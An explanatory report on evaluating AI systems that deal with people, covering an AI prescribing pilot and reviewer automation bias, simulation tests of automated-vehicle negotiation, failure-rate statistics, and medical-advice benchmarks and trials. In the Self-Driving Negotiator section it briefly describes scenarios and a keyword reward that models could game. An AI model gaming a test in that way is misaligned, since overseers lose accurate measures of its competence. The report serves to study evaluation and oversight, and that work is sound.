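The design has several strengths. The drugs are low-risk, the app can't prescribe anything outside its list, and the company has to earn each reduction in oversight. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board will oversee the reviews.

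The numbers are small, though. If none of the first 100 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without serious harm, it could still be as high as 0.6%. Serious harm from acne creams is rare enough that we would expect a clean record anyway. That record would be little evidence of safety with riskier drugs such as birth control, which KSL reports Nolla is exploring.

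A monthly 10% sample will also miss many rare errors. Suppose the app writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are wrong. A random sample has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one of the five, and the reviewer would then have to recognize the mistake. Reviewing every side effect and escalation should catch some of the others, but not the cases where a patient gets a cream that doesn't suit them and stops using it.

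Reviewers who work only from the app's records lack the same information as the AI. For example, doctors advise against some acne treatments in pregnancy. If a patient leaves her pregnancy off the questionnaire, the app and both physicians can agree on the wrong prescription.

### Reviewers who agree too readily

An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, uses AI to renew prescriptions that doctors have already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the physicians worked with Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. Even so, the physicians disagreed with about 9% of the recommendations. Some of those renewals may have been safe,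 but without a reviewer the AI would have made them all.

The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued in a joint letter to the chair of Utah's licensing board that agreement with reviewers doesn't by itself show that a tool is safe to work alone. ACP pointed out that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse. A physician who is asked only whether to approve the renewal might miss the worsening condition, just as the AI did.

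Agreement can also be high because reviewers defer to the system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

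This was an experiment, and doctors may take more care with a real patient waiting. But the suggestions in the experiment were wrong about a quarter of the time. A reviewer whose system is wrong once in 200 cases may go weeks without seeing a mistake, and has much less reason to stay alert. The distracted safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash had a similar job.

Over-reliance is a particular problem for staged pilots, because the state uses agreement between the AI and the physicians to decide when it can reduce the physicians' role. A physician who approved everything without reading it would produce 100% agreement. Having two physicians review each case separately helps only if at least one of them reads it carefully. The check would be stronger if the physicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. Nolla could also include a few prescriptions it knows to be wrong and count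 how many the physicians catch. That would give an estimate of e_referred, which the agreement rate can't provide.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools shouldn't practise medicine on their own and that he doubts they can meet the high standards this would require, HealthDay reports. Keeping a physician in the process answers this objection only if the physician actually makes a judgement. HealthDay notes that every Nolla prescription will carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it, so the name alone doesn't show that anyone has checked the prescription.

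### Advice with no reviewer

Nolla's patients can message a physician through the app at any time. Clinicians have supervised AMIE, Google's experimental medical interviewer, in trials. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about a headache has no clinician reviewing the conversation.

The chatbot can still say "see a doctor", but the patient then has to decide whether to go, find an appointment, perhaps pay for it, and explain everything again to someone who hasn't read the conversation. Patients can also argue the chatbot out of that advice, as some of the reluctant patients in the sleep-apnoea study did.

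Advising everyone to see a doctor isn't a good solution either. It would raise q until the chatbot was of little use, and people who have followed that advice several times for nothing may ignore it when it matters. The chatbot has to get more of these judgements right by itself than Nolla's app does, and with less information. If it is confidently wrong, only the patient can catch the mistake, and the Oxford trial showed how hard that is.

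## Testing social competence in driving

The easiest way to test an ADS in realistic traffic is to replay a recorded scene with the ADS in place of one of the cars. This works for checking whether the ADS detects a red light or keeps its distance from a parked van. Replay can't test negotiation, because the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the ADS does.

Suppose a recording shows an oncoming driver who slows down to let another car turn left, then speeds up once it has gone. An ADS that starts the turn a second later will still be in the junction when the recorded driver speeds up, so the replay will show a crash that a real driver would have avoided by waiting a moment longer. Replay can also make an ADS look better than it is. If the ADS cuts in front of a driver who happened to be slowing down for another reason, it passes the test, though most drivers would have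 had to brake hard.

### Reactive agents

The alternative is to fill the simulator with reactive agents, simulated road users that respond to what the tested vehicle does. If the ADS hesitates, an agent can go first, and if the ADS edges forward, the agent can brake. Each agent follows a model of how people behave, such as a set of formulas or a neural network trained on recorded traffic, so the test is only as good as that model. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) points out that the simple models common in the field misrepresent human drivers.

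An ADS can also do well because the agents behave the way its planner assumes people do. If the agents and the planner use the same equations for how people respond, the planner can predict what every agent will do, and a perfect score shows only that the ADS calculates correctly.

People also behave differently around automated cars, so a model based on today's traffic may predict their behaviour poorly as more cars become automated. *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles, potential implications for traffic microsimulation* (2023) found that people's driving changes with the mix of vehicles around them. *Cyclists’ intentions to yield for automated cars at intersections* found, in an online experiment with 1,009 participants, that people with right of way yielded more often to an automated car than to a traditional one. However, they yielded less often to an automated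 car that could communicate its intentions than to a traditional car. A model based on encounters with human drivers would get both cases wrong, though people may choose differently on a bicycle than when watching a video.

The models are improving. IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026) describes one, developed with Waymo, that brakes and swerves much as people do in three kinds of emergency. But drivers mostly negotiate earlier, while both still have time to change their minds.

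### Self-Driving Negotiator

*Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026) tests how language models negotiate with other road users, and much of the work went into stopping models from passing without negotiating. On each turn, the model reads a description of each road user's position, speed and recent movement. It replies with an acceleration and a manoeuvre, such as proceed, yield or stop. The simulator then advances half a second, and the other road user responds.

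The test has three scenarios. In the first, two cars meet at a T-junction with nothing to indicate who goes first. In the second, a pedestrian moves toward the road and either crosses or stops short. In the third, the model has to merge beside a driver who may or may not make room.

Before each run, the simulator randomly chooses the other road user's intent and hides it from the model. The first description can be identical whichever intent it chose, although the correct actions are opposite. When a car approaches the junction at a steady speed, the model should go if the driver is about to brake and wait if the driver is about to continue straight through. Sometimes the only way to find out is to creep forward, because a driver who is willing to yield may not brake until the model's car gets close. The third turn's description therefore depends on what the model did on the first two, and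 a fixed list of questions and answers couldn't reproduce this.

A model might still do well by luck if one action usually worked. To rule this out, Kumar scripted an "expert" that uses a few simple rules to respond to the other road user's movements, and compared it with policies that ignore those movements. Automatic checks require the expert to beat both always proceeding and always stopping in every scenario. At the junction, always proceeding caused a crash in half the runs, and always stopping never got the car through. Kumar dropped several other scenarios, including a four-way stop, because models could game them or they were trivial to grade.

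The score depends on what the car does, and is highest for reaching the goal cleanly and lowest for a collision. An early version also gave credit for explanations that used words like "safe" and "yield", but Kumar removed this because a model could earn it without driving any better. A separate measure compares the model's manoeuvres with the other road user's hidden intent. This distinguishes a model that misreads the other road user from one that reads them correctly but acts too late. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, scored 0.92 on this measure at the junction but got through only 58% of the time.

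Kumar first tried to make the test harder by adding random noise to the other car's movements, but this made no difference to DeepSeek V3.2, since a model can average out noise over several turns. Changing when useful information appears worked better. On the second level, both intents look the same until the cars are close. On the third, the other driver bluffs, for example by braking gently and then pressing on as soon as the tested car moves. The safe response is to wait until the other driver has clearly committed by stopping. Between the first and third levels, Qwen3-30B's success rate at the junction fell from 0.90 to 0.40 and DeepSeek's from 0.90 to 0.60, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed close to 1.00. Few drivers bluff on purpose, but one who slows down to read a street sign and then carries on gives the same misleading cue.

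The main results come from 200 runs of each scenario on the easiest level.

| | Junction | Pedestrian | Merge | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
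| Always proceed | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Scripted expert | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Three of the six models did worse on average than a car that always proceeds, and all six did worse than that car on the merge. The junction was much easier, and three models scored above 0.90 there. The expert scored only 0.89 in another set of runs that Kumar reports.

DeepSeek was the best model at the junction and the worst with pedestrians. It would brake for a pedestrian who was only feinting, then inch forward, and it ran out of time in 65% of runs. Brown and colleagues saw a similar halting problem in real robotaxis.

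Ranking these failures by success rate is misleading because it treats waiting too long and hitting a pedestrian as equally bad. Always proceeding succeeded in 61% of the pedestrian runs and hit the pedestrian in the other 39%. DeepSeek succeeded in only 17%, but it timed out in 65%, so it hit the pedestrian in at most about 18% and was safer for pedestrians. Kumar's reward would be a better headline figure because it penalizes collisions more heavily than delays.

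The simulated drivers may also be too crude. Kumar says that always stopping is likely to cause deadlock, but it led to collisions in 52% of the junction runs and 64% of the merges. It isn't clear why, but human drivers seldom run into a car that has stopped in front of them.

The test is deliberately narrow. The scenes are described in text, so a model never has to spot a pedestrian itself, and each scene involves only one other road user. One person wrote the simulated drivers, the expert that beats them and the scoring rules. No people took the test, so nobody knows how an ordinary driver would score. The models tested are well behind today's best, which might already do much better.

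### Testing the simulated road users

Self-Driving Negotiator tests the driver and assumes that the other road users behave realistically. SocioDrive-Bench, introduced in *CausalDrive* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a simulator's road users react believably. It contains 20,000 video clips labelled with who did what to whom, such as a car cutting in and forcing the one behind to brake. About 80% come from recordings of real traffic, and the rest come from a simulator because recordings of competent drivers contain few crashes.

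The researchers used it to test CausalDrive, which generates video of what a car's front camera would see as the car moves. They had this car make aggressive manoeuvres, such as forcing its way into a lane, and measured how often neighbouring cars slowed down. The neighbouring cars never slowed down in replayed recordings, because recorded cars can't respond. They slowed down 12.5% of the time in Vista, an earlier video generator, and 82% of the time in CausalDrive.

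But the researchers got the 82% by prompting CausalDrive with "Polite". The result shows that its road users can react and follow instructions, but not that they react as people would, because the researchers don't report how often human drivers yield to the same manoeuvres. They also count a false collision whenever the neighbour doesn't yield, although some real drivers would refuse to make room. A simulator in which everyone gives way would get a perfect score and make a pushy ADS look safe.

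The prompt is still useful because a tester can run the same manoeuvre against polite and aggressive drivers. The tester would have to set the proportion of each before the test, preferably to match the city where the ADS will operate. A developer who could choose the proportion after seeing the results could make almost any car look considerate.

### Tests with people

If people control the other cars in a test, no model of human drivers is needed. Scarì and colleagues found that researchers who design planners seldom test them this way, and that when they do, they mostly aim to show that the software can run in real time. The study that introduced one of the most influential planners had eight participants, who saw the road from above.

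Scarì and colleagues propose measuring how an encounter affects the human driver, how the driver perceives the other car, how much effort the encounter takes, and how well the automated car performs. They tried these measures on that same planner. Twenty people, in ten pairs, wore virtual-reality headsets and drove towards a merge, sometimes on the main road and sometimes on the slip road. In half of their 40 trials the other car was automated, but they believed they were always driving with each other, which kept them from looking for robotic behaviour. The automated cars were different colours from the human ones, so participants could say afterwards whether any colour had driven oddly.

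| What they measured | How | Result with the automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the driver | Buttons on the steering wheel to report feeling safe or unsafe | Drivers felt safe less often |
| Perception | Questionnaire after the drive | 13 of 20 noticed that some colours drove differently |
| Effort | Eye-tracking | Drivers spent significantly longer looking at the other car |
| Performance | Collisions, and who went first | Collisions in about 3% of trials, against 1% between humans |

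The difference in collisions was not statistically significant. If collisions had been the only safety measure, the researchers would have had little reason to think the planner bothered anyone. The other measures showed that people found the planner harder to deal with. One participant said that the green car, which was automated, "didn't know what he wanted to do".

People also adapted to it in opposite ways. Of the 13 who noticed a difference, five said they took the initiative, for instance by speeding up to get ahead of the automated cars, and seven became more cautious. A reactive agent based on the average driver would not adapt in either way.

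Some of the awkwardness may have come from the experiment itself. The researchers had to retune the planner for their simulator, and one participant remembered the automated cars skidding and crashing. Drivers' longer looks at the other car may reflect curiosity rather than effort. Most participants were students or researchers at Delft University of Technology, with an average age of about 26. The researchers left trials with collisions out of the other measures, so those measures don't include the worst encounters.

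A more direct way to measure understanding is to freeze the simulator and ask the driver what the other car is about to do, but this interrupts the encounter. Another method is to show recordings to observers. *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models* (2024) linked two simulators so that either a person or a program could drive the car cutting in, and showed videos to 92 people. This method lets many people judge the same manoeuvre, but they don't have to respond to the car or worry about being hit. About half of these viewers had less than three years' driving experience or none. The researchers thought that testing this on real roads would be almost impossible because repeated cut-ins would be expensive and dangerous.

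### The parking lot in Austin

On a closed course, testers can use the real car, with its own sensors, without endangering the public. Waymo used two cars in its four-hour trial with Austin's school buses in December 2025, and School Transportation News reports that the school district's staff did everything the company asked. Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transport, said that afterwards "they had another two or three violations."

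A parking lot is a good place to check whether the cameras can make out each bus's lights and stop arm from different angles, but the East Oltorf Street incident the following month would be hard to reproduce there. Other cars drove past the bus while the Waymo waited, and a remote agent then gave the Waymo the wrong answer.

Four hours is also too short to reveal a rare fault. If each car approached a bus every two minutes, probably an optimistic rate, Waymo would have had 240 encounters. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 encounters would not appear in 79% of sessions that long. Such trials can help engineers find out why a car fails, but they can't show that failures are rare.

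### How many encounters are enough

Suppose that an ADS fails in a proportion p of encounters, and that the encounters are independent. The chance of no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough encounters that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, n encounters without a failure show with about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Showing that an ADS fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure. 240 parking-lot runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 1.25%. At that rate, a fleet that met 3,000 school buses a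 week could still pass nearly 40 of them illegally.

A single failure raises the number of encounters needed from 30,000 to about 47,000. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 30,000, three times better than the target, has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 encounters, so a regulator that required zero failures over that many encounters would reject most systems that good.

The encounters must also resemble those the ADS will meet in service, and the software must stay the same throughout. A fleet that meets 3,000 school buses a week would reach 30,000 in ten weeks, but a new software release halfway through could change the failure rate, as Waymo's did in August 2025. Freeway traffic breaks are so much rarer that a fleet might never meet 30,000 of them. Simulation can supply that many encounters, but if it models people unrealistically, the results are weak evidence of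 how the ADS will behave around real people.

### What crash counts miss

On-road monitoring counts failures in real traffic. Cameras on Austin's school buses let the district count Waymo's illegal passes without relying on the company to report them. This works because the law defines exactly what an illegal pass is.

Nobody has put cameras at four-way stops to record how long robotaxis hesitate. Crash records can't fill this gap, because they would not include incidents like the one in the Copenhagen researchers' video, where a family jumped back onto the pavement. A crash also may not be traced to an ADS that helped cause it, for example when an impatient driver pulls out to pass a stationary robotaxi and hits someone else.

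Small delays also add up, even without a crash. A robotaxi that holds up ten people for 20 seconds at each of 50 junctions causes nearly three hours of delay in total. An operator could use the car's sensors to record how long it waited when it could have gone, how many vehicles queued behind it, and how often it and another car both started and then stopped. Human drivers hold people up too, so a comparison would need the same measurements for them.

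The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV found a similar gap in the tests that regulators use to approve vehicles. According to eDriving's summary of SWOV's 2025 report, *Social driving behavior in automated driving*, simulations, real-world trials and monitoring of vehicles in service are all poorly suited to detecting social failings. Many tests cover a narrow range of conditions, and much of the monitoring relies on reports after something has gone wrong. Regulators don't yet require an ADS to drive in a socially aware way or test whether it does. SWOV warns that improvements "may come only after incidents occur", which is roughly what happened with school buses in Austin.

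New international rules, described by S&P Global, call for simulation, track tests, real-world trials and continuous monitoring after deployment. More such testing will help only if testers know which social failings to look for. SWOV therefore wants clearer definitions, as well as driving simulators with better models of human behaviour.

### Turning "social" into a requirement

European rules already use social language. *Safe AV-human interaction*, by the Dutch research organization TNO, quotes the requirement for "responsible, predictable, and conflict-avoiding behaviour". Engineers have to decide what this means before they can test it. In its StreetProof programme, TNO is trying to translate such phrases into measurable requirements.

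TNO's *Competent Human Drivers Models for Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a method for testing social competence in driving. Researchers first identify what people in a particular place expect of drivers, including fairness and politeness as well as obeying the law. They write each expectation as a mathematical statement and weight it by its relative importance. They then find the range of values that competent human drivers stay within. The resulting test shows where a human or AI driver needs to improve.

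For example, "let people merge" might become "if a car beside you is indicating, and you can open a two-second gap by braking gently, do so within three seconds." These numbers are invented, but TNO would take such values from local driving data, so the test would be different in a city where people merge into smaller gaps. When expectations conflict, the priorities prevent an ADS from losing marks for refusing to make room when a lorry is close behind.

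This is much more useful to an engineer than "be predictable", and it could detect a car that never crashes but never lets anyone in. But it could also make a flexible custom rigid, a risk that Tennant and colleagues identified. A human driver might ignore the three-second limit because the merging driver has just waved them on.

Driving data can establish only what drivers do, which in Bicchieri's terms is the empirical expectation. Deciding which drivers count as competent involves a judgement about what drivers ought to do. TNO's last step is to ask people whether the resulting behaviour is acceptable, and the answer may depend on whom it asks. For example, the driver who gets to merge and the driver waiting behind may disagree about whether the same gap was acceptable.

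## Testing medical advice, from examination questions to clinical trials

Medical advice seldom has a result as obvious as a collision, because people usually get better whether or not they act on it. Testers therefore have to decide what to give the model and who will judge its reply. The table lists the main methods, from least to most like real use.

| Method | What goes in | Who or what grades it | What it misses |
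|---|---|---|---|
| Examination questions | A complete written case and a choice of answers | An answer key | Whether the model would have obtained the facts itself |
| Rubric-scored conversations | A fixed conversation that ends with the user's message | A language model applying doctors' criteria | What the user does next |
| Harm ratings | A real case written up by a doctor | Specialists' ratings of each possible action | How patients describe their own problems |
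| Simulated users | A language model playing the patient | An answer key, a model or doctors | What real people leave out or misread |
| Standardised patients | A trained actor | The actor and doctors | Real illness and worry |
| Supervised clinic study | Real patients | Doctors, patients and later medical records | What would have happened without the AI |
| Randomized trial | People assigned to groups by chance | A comparison of the groups' results | Rare harms and later versions of the model |
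| Monitoring after release | Ordinary use | Whoever investigates a problem | Harm that nobody connects with the chatbot |

### Examination questions

In an examination benchmark, the model chooses an answer and a program checks it against the key. This requires few resources and can reveal gaps in medical knowledge, but leading models have few left. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* reports that they get near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams. Such a test is saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to separate better models from worse ones. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) adds that scores can be misleadingly high if the questions have leaked into the training data.

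Exam questions also rarely include false advice from an apparently reliable source, so a model could answer them all correctly and still accept such advice. Live Science describes a study that tested 20 models on false medical claims. The models accepted the claims about 9% of the time when they were written in the casual style of a Reddit post, but 46% of the time when the same claims were in formal clinical language, such as a hospital discharge note. One note recommended drinking cold milk every day for bleeding in the oesophagus.

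### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, uses 5,000 conversations about health. The model reads each one and writes the next reply. In place of an answer key, each conversation has a rubric, a list of things a good reply should or shouldn't do. The rubrics came from 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model, GPT-4.1, decides which ones the reply meets. The score is:

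score = points from all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points available

A model's overall score is the average of its scores across conversations. OpenAI sorts the conversations into seven themes. The context-seeking theme tests whether the model notices that important information is missing and asks for it. Other themes include emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty.

Take the woman who asked which stretches would help her sore calf and didn't mention her hernia operation. An invented rubric for her message might look like this, with three possible replies:

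| Criterion | Points | Confident reply | Long reply | Questioning reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about recent surgery, bed rest or long journeys | +8 | – | – | +8 |
| Explains which symptoms need care the same day | +6 | – | +6 | +6 |
| Suggests gentle stretches if the cause is a strain | +4 | +4 | +4 | – |
| Uses plain language | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| States that the cause is a strain | −8 | −8 | – | – |
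| Score out of 20 | | −2 (−10%) | 12 (60%) | 16 (80%) |

The long reply scores 60% without finding out about the operation. The woman might read its list of symptoms, decide that none of them applies to her, and start stretching. The questioning reply should score higher, as it does, but HealthBench never supplies her answer, so it can't detect a model that asks about surgery, learns of the hernia repair, and recommends the stretches anyway.

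When OpenAI released HealthBench, its o3 model scored 60% and the older GPT-4o scored 32%. On a subset of 1,000 especially difficult conversations, no model scored above 32%. GPT-5 reached 46% on that subset in August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. A successor, HealthBench Professional (2026), covers tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot, so it is less relevant to advice for the public. OpenAI designed both tests and sells some of the models they rank, but it has published HealthBench's conversations and rubrics for others to use.

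### Grading by a language model

HealthBench uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to mark replies because doctors couldn't mark 5,000 of them every time a company updated its model. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's marks with doctors' marks and found that they matched about as closely as different doctors' marks matched each other.

*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects evidence that human examiners are unreliable. In one British clinical examination for doctors, the examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. In a computing course, 28 graders who shared a rubric barely agreed with one another, and individual graders were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. The paper concludes that testers must validate any examiner, human or AI.

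Averaging several doctors' marks removes much of the difference between strict and lenient doctors. But if a model grader prefers long answers, averaging ten of its marks doesn't remove that preference, because all ten share it. In the study of personal health records by Sayres and colleagues, for example, the AI rater preferred answers based on the full notes, but the clinicians didn't.

Testers can check for this by having doctors mark a random sample of replies without seeing the model's marks. Testers should compare the two sets of marks for each type of criterion, because overall agreement could hide that a grader is good at detecting plain language but bad at judging whether a referral was urgent enough.

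### Counting harm

A rubric score is a sum, so a clear explanation can partly make up for a missed emergency. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) counts harmful errors instead. It uses 100 cases across ten specialties, selected from 16,399 questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists about their patients.

The researchers used eight language models to generate good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. They merged similar suggestions, which left 4,249 actions. Three doctors rated each action on a nine-point scale that covered whether its benefits outweighed its harms and how badly taking a wrong action or leaving out a right one could hurt the patient. The researchers then prompted 31 models for advice on each case and compared it with the ratings.

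The share of cases in which a model's advice could have caused severe harm ranged from 8.7% for the best model to 22.2% for the worst. Always recommending reassurance and nothing else would have risked severe harm in about 29% of cases.

Omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, accounted for 76.6% of the severe errors. The cases themselves partly explain this high share, because 63.9% of severe errors were omissions even when the researchers chose actions at random. But the models left out important actions more often than this would explain. A test that checks only for dangerous statements would miss most of these errors, since a reply can be accurate and still not mention the scan the patient needs.

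This also affects how developers should make a model cautious. Wu and colleagues measured "restraint", the tendency to avoid actions whose benefit is uncertain, and found that models were safest at a moderate level of it. Prompting models to recommend more made GPT-5 safer, because it was very restrained, but made Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe, because it already recommended a lot.

Scores on MedQA, the licensing-exam benchmark, did not significantly predict safety. Two general benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.64, but each left about 60% of the variation in safety between models unexplained. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher on safety than ten doctors who worked on 30 of the cases without AI.

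The count of severe errors is probably conservative in one respect, because the researchers moved an error to a lower category unless all three doctors rated it as severe. But these were only potential harms, and a doctor reading the advice might have caught some of them. The cases also came from doctors, who had already examined the patients and picked out the relevant facts. NOHARM can therefore detect a model's failure to recommend a blood test, but not its failure to ask about a hernia operation.

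### Why one good answer isn't enough

The same chatbot can give different answers to the same question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

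Arithmetic explains much of this drop. If a model gets each answer right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴). A patient who asks it four questions in one conversation has the same 89% chance of getting four correct answers.

Consistency testing can also show whether a chatbot fails on the same cases every time or at random. Suppose that two chatbots each give the right advice in 97 of 100 emergency cases. The first always gets the same three cases wrong, perhaps because they involve a condition it handles badly. The second has a 3% chance of getting any given case wrong. Testers couldn't distinguish the two from a single run, but they could by running each case ten times. Someone with the condition that the first chatbot handles badly would get bad advice however often they asked. If the second gave them bad advice, asking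 again would usually produce a different answer, which would at least warn them that something was wrong.

The exact figures don't carry over to medicine, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But medical testers can use the same method, and it matters more when an occasional wrong answer can do serious harm. For a chatbot that has to recognize strokes, the result of its worst run is more informative than its average.

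### Simulated users and standardised patients

All of these tests use fixed text. To test a whole conversation, someone or something has to answer the model's questions.

Simulated users are cheaper than real participants. Testers can run thousands of conversations overnight and change one detail at a time, as the sleep-apnoea study did when it paired cooperative patients with reluctant ones. This makes simulated users good for finding faults, such as a model that never asks about medicines. They are much less reliable for estimating how often people will be harmed, because the simulated users in the Oxford trial did better than real people. Testers also need a different simulator from the one the developer used to improve the model, because the model may have learned to interview that one in particular.

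Standardised patients are actors trained to present the same case in the same way to every clinician or system tested. Medical schools use them in examinations where students see a different patient in each room, and the experiment with unannounced patients used the same method to test doctors. The actor knows which facts to volunteer and which to reveal only if asked, so the test can measure whether an AI asks for the facts that the actor holds back. After the consultation, the actor can rate how well the AI listened, while doctors judge its questions and advice.

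Google's AMIE matched or beat primary-care doctors on diagnosis in such tests, but the doctors were at a disadvantage because they had to communicate by typing. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, later tested AMIE with real patients, who tended to rate it lower than the actors had, most clearly on trust. Fewer than half of the real patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential, or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Actors are badly placed to judge this because they have no private information at stake.

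### AMIE at a Boston clinic

The study took place between April and November 2025 at a primary-care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Patients who had booked an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE from home up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who was supposed to receive a transcript and summary before the visit.

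A second doctor watched each conversation live over a video call. This supervisor had to stop the chat if there was an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else, if the AI caused serious distress, if its advice could do clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After the chat, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

Of the 114 people who started, 98 finished the chat and attended their appointment. *The Lancet* published the results in October 2026. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the supervisors didn't have to stop any of the 98 conversations, but they found one hallucination (a false statement by the model) and added a clinical clarification in five cases.

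An earlier version of the paper, from March, describes three remarks by supervisors. One supervisor asked about further symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE for treating a past operation as upcoming. Two of the three remarks concerned emergencies, and an ordinary chatbot user has no supervisor to step in. The published version seems to count more kinds of remark.

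There were no safety stops in 98 conversations, so by the rule of three the true rate is probably below about 3%. That is useful evidence that a larger trial would be reasonably safe, but a 3% rate would still mean 30,000 stops in a million conversations. The corrections are more informative. If supervisors corrected or added to six of the 98 chats, the highest number that Live Well News considers possible, the true rate is plausibly between 2% and 13%.

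Those figures apply only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, so the study couldn't measure how often AMIE would miss one. The researchers also excluded known pregnancies and mental-health complaints, and patients needed a computer because supervisors had to see their screens. Two people who passed this screening still had to leave because their conversations revealed a pregnancy-related or mental-health concern that didn't match the reason recorded for the appointment.

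Doctors returned surveys for 60 of the appointments and had read AMIE's report before 44 of them. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* reports that they found the report helpful in 33 cases and thought it might have changed their approach in 25. Because the study had no comparison group of similar patients who didn't use AMIE, we can't tell whether any changes were improvements, or whether a good paper questionnaire would have helped as much. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that one doctor worried that seeing lymphoma, a cancer, on the list of possible diagnoses had made the patient anxious.

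AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, but its first choice was right in only 56%. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE was scored against a clinician's judgement. In many of these cases, the doctor may have read AMIE's list before making the diagnosis. If the list influenced the doctor, AMIE would appear more accurate than it was. Its accuracy was a little higher in these cases, though the difference wasn't significant.

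The researchers also had doctors who didn't know which was which compare AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the patients' own doctors. The evaluators found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value. This is unsurprising, since AMIE couldn't examine the patients or see their records. The evaluators offered a guess about who had written the answers in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right, so the blinding worked only partly.

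The study also tested two versions of AMIE, because the system became too slow halfway through and the researchers replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the work.

### Randomized trials

To find out whether AMIE helps, researchers could randomly assign half of the patients to use it and give the rest an ordinary appointment. Chance would then make the groups similar, apart from the AI. The trial would have to be much larger than the Boston study. If a proportion p₁ of the control group gets the wrong level of care, and the AI lowers this to p₂, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

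n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

A trial needs about 1,350 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in an event rate from 10% to 7% at the usual 5% significance level. To have the same chance of detecting a halving of a serious harm that affects 1% of patients, it needs about 4,700 per group. The Boston team needed about seven months to complete 100 conversations.

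The Oxford trial was randomized and large enough to compare its groups, but its participants only imagined being ill. Brodeur and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which real patients gave their history to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The chatbot made consultations more efficient, and patients thought their care was better coordinated. But every patient still saw a specialist, so the trial provides little evidence about people who rely on a chatbot to decide whether to seek care.

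Other studies follow what people do after using a symptom checker. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarizes a study in which Cotte and colleagues looked at changes in patients' plans and in the care they sought. They concluded that the tool reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. Measuring what people did is much better than only grading the chatbot's reply. But people also change their plans because their symptoms get better or worse, and only a comparison group can separate this from the tool's effect.

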